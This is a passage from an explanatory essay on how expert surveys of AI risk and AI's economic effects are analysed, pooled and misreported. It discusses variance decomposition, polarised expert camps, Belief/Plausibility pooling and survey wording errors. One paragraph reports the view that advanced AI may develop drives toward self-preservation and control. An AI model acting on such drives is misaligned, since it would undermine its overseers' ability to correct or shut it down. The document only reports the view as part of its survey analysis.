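All the variance comes from the first term (uncertainty) in the first panel and from the second term (disagreement) in the second. The panel with nine answers of 0.1% and one of 50% is in between, with 54% uncertainty and 46% disagreement. But about 97% of that uncertainty comes from the dissenter, since the others are nearly certain that nothing will happen. The split doesn't show this, so it is useful alongside the list of answers but shouldn't replace it.

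Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed version of this calculation in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to find out whether economists disagree about the future of the American economy because they expect AI to advance at different speeds or because they expect the same AI to have different effects.

Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. For outcomes such as economic growth, they also gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once overall and once on the assumption of rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of percentiles, then calculated what the two curves implied for slow and moderate progress combined. They pooled the curves by probability averaging because methods that aim for a well-calibrated forecast would have removed the disagreement they wanted to measure. Then they split the variance into four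 parts:

| Source of variance | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

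Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement among economists, which is almost entirely about how AI would affect the economy rather than how fast AI will advance.

The figure in the last row is only 0.3%, even though the economists disagreed about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But this disagreement affects growth forecasts only as much as growth depends on the scenario. The published shares imply that the pooled forecast for annual growth was only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress. A 13-point gap between two economists on the chance of rapid progress would therefore move their growth forecasts apart by only about 0.13 points. So the 0.3% is small partly because the economists expect even very capable AI to change growth little by 2030.

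The method has two other weaknesses. For between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, the two curves were inconsistent with each other, and the researchers dropped those answers. This can happen when someone gives rapid progress a high probability and expects it to change the outcome a lot, but gives a narrow overall range for that outcome. Dropping these answers may have made the scenarios look less important than the panel thought they were. The economists may also have imagined different things when they read "rapid progress", in which case some disagreement about AI would be counted as disagreement about economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but think it was small because the economists interpreted the scenarios in similar ways in their written reasons.

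A result with four parts is easy to misquote. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) repeats a line from a Twitter thread that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is the sum of the last two rows. Disagreement accounts for 0.3% of the variance, and the rest of the 5.2% comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

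Variance also doesn't measure the tail. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62% now. The pooled distribution gives a more than 14% chance that the share will be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving work. The paper's charts stop at 45%, but a label at the edge gives the probability of lower values. Any survey whose chart cuts off the tail should include such a label.

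### When nobody is near the middle

Suppose five experts say 0.1% and five say 50%. The median and the mean are both 25.05%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.07%, but no expert on the panel gave either estimate. Readers need to know that there are two groups, and a histogram shows this.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that AI experts fall into two groups. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, worry about catastrophe and expect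 advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

An overall average can hide disagreement between groups. The statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a mean rating of 3.13, close to neutral. Industry professionals averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.57.

The evidence for two camps is weaker than the summary suggests. Field inferred the camps from correlations between answers, but a single smooth range of opinion from very relaxed to very worried would produce the same correlations. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship programme, which also supported the study. The groups also agreed on some things, and 77% of respondents overall thought that technical AI researchers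 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Thinking the risks overstated had a correlation of −0.23 with knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation). That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers, and causation could run in either direction, since worried people have more reason to read about safety.

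Despite its title, Field's study reports no numerical estimates of p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites it as evidence of two polarised camps, one with a low p(doom) and the other with a high one. Those camps may well exist, but Field would have had to ask for probabilities and publish their distribution to show it.

### Belief and Plausibility

A histogram of probabilities doesn't show whether an expert who answers 50% has strong evidence on both sides or almost none. Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes publishing two numbers that do. Belief is the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen. Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. In his division of each expert's view into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), this means:

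Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

The two numbers can show that experts with very different estimates disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn points out that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25% could have exactly the same Belief. If both groups put C at 0.0005, the sceptics would reach 0.1% with N at 0.4995, and the concerned experts would reach 25% with N at 0.0015.

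Combining experts takes more work. Suppose a sceptic gives C = 0.001, N = 0.899 and I = 0.1, a probability of about 0.1%. A dissenter gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a probability of 50%. The analyst multiplies each part of one view by each part of the other:

- Products that support catastrophe (both experts say C, or one says C and the other is ignorant) add up to 0.031.
- Products that support no catastrophe add up to 0.659.
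- The product of the two ignorances is 0.04.
- Products in which one expert says C and the other says N add up to 0.27. This is the conflict.

The analyst can then handle the conflict with Yager's rule, which adds it to ignorance, or Dempster's rule, which removes it and scales up the rest to total 1. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part and scales the results to total 1.

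| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 10% |
| Dissenter | 30% | 70% |
| Yager's rule | 3.1% | 34% |
| Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 2.4% | 30% |

The combined Plausibility ranges from about 10% to 34%, depending on the rule. With a larger panel, the rules can give absurdly different results. Suppose ten experts each give catastrophe 0.1 and no catastrophe 0.9, with no ignorance, and all ten answers are combined at once. Dempster's rule gives a Plausibility of about 1 in 3.5 billion, because it treats every answer as new evidence against the catastrophe. Yager's rule gives 65%, because it counts every possible conflict among the ten as ignorance, although they all gave the same answer. Lohn concedes that no rule is always right and that some combinations produce paradoxes, but he thinks analysts would learn from examining the conflict between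 experts instead of averaging it away.

A second objection is that the numbers don't settle decisions. A precaution that costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 10%. A Belief of 3.1% and a Plausibility of 34% fall on either side of that threshold. That range may describe the evidence accurately, but the government still has to decide whether to take the precaution.

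Plausibility is also easy to misuse. An expert who knows nothing has a Plausibility of 100%, and many readers would take "34% plausible" to mean a 34% chance. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI could lead to "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and that these might motivate stronger policy. A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking his two extra questions and publishing each expert's answers next to the probability, without combining them.

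### How reports go wrong

On 29 July 2026, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) covered the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The headline continued "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The study has no such result. Its nearest figure is an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe, which the article's first sentence correctly describes as a 20% chance. The headline implies that four in five scientists think AI couldn't develop these capabilities.

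Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The figure is the experts', but they were estimating the probability that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe, not the probability that AI would gain them. A financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths would also count as a catastrophe.

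The other error started with the researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, then 339 experts, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what happened. The 23% was therefore a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario, not the probability of that scenario, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

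Yarrow Bouchard, who made that comparison, raised the problem in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). A fuller account by the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far a forecast of the panel's verdict can be from a person's own belief. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if progress is slower. An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should then answer 36%:

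0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The distortion is worst in the tail. With the same expectations about the panel, an expert who thinks rapid progress is impossible should answer 20%, and an answer of 23% corresponds to a belief of only about 4%. Nobody can convert the published figure back to the experts' own beliefs, because the survey didn't ask what they expected of one another. Some of them probably misread the question and gave their own probability, and at least one superforecaster later said he had done so.

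The Institute corrected the wording within weeks. Its researchers explained that they had asked for a forecast of the panel's vote because, unlike a direct probability, it can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. They added that the report had other evidence for its main findings, and titotal accepts that this was one question out of 18. He suggests asking for the expert's own probability first and the forecast of the panel second. Critics could find the error only because the report printed the complete question, which is a good reason to always print it.

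### The case for publishing less

A longer report is harder to use. The Delphi study covers 24 risks, two scenarios and five levels of severity, which makes 240 average probabilities, not counting individual experts' answers. Few ministers or journalists will read them all, and those who want a particular number can probably find it. MIT News quotes a different Axios story about the same study, which put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 12%, not one in five. Both figures are correct, since the 12% assumes pragmatic mitigations, but a reader who sees only one won't know that.

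A histogram also shows careless answers as prominently as considered ones. If three people in a hundred type 50% without thinking, an alarmed reader can report that some experts see an even chance of catastrophe, and a sceptical reader can use the same three answers to dismiss the survey. Organisers can reduce this problem by recontacting people who gave extreme answers and marking on the chart which answers they confirmed.

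However, publishing one number doesn't prevent distortion. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 about the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines didn't show that this figure was a median or that the question also covered outcomes short of extinction.

Experiments on topics other than AI suggest that ordinary readers can cope with some uncertainty. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues showed people statistics with and without a margin of error, including in a test on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges lowered trust only slightly, and vague verbal warnings lowered it more. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had participants decide whether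 to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature.

The evidence on officials is less encouraging. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers who read the results of development programmes paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. None of these experiments tested a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe or a panel split into two camps, so an organiser should ask a few intended readers what a draft means to them.

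A layered report can serve both readers who want a summary and those who want the details. MIT's website for the Delphi study lets visitors open the probabilities for all five levels of severity and read the experts' comments. For the ten-expert panel, the first layer could be two sentences: "The median expert gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. One of the ten gave 50%, which raises the mean to 5.1%." The table, the chart and the data can follow for readers who want to check.
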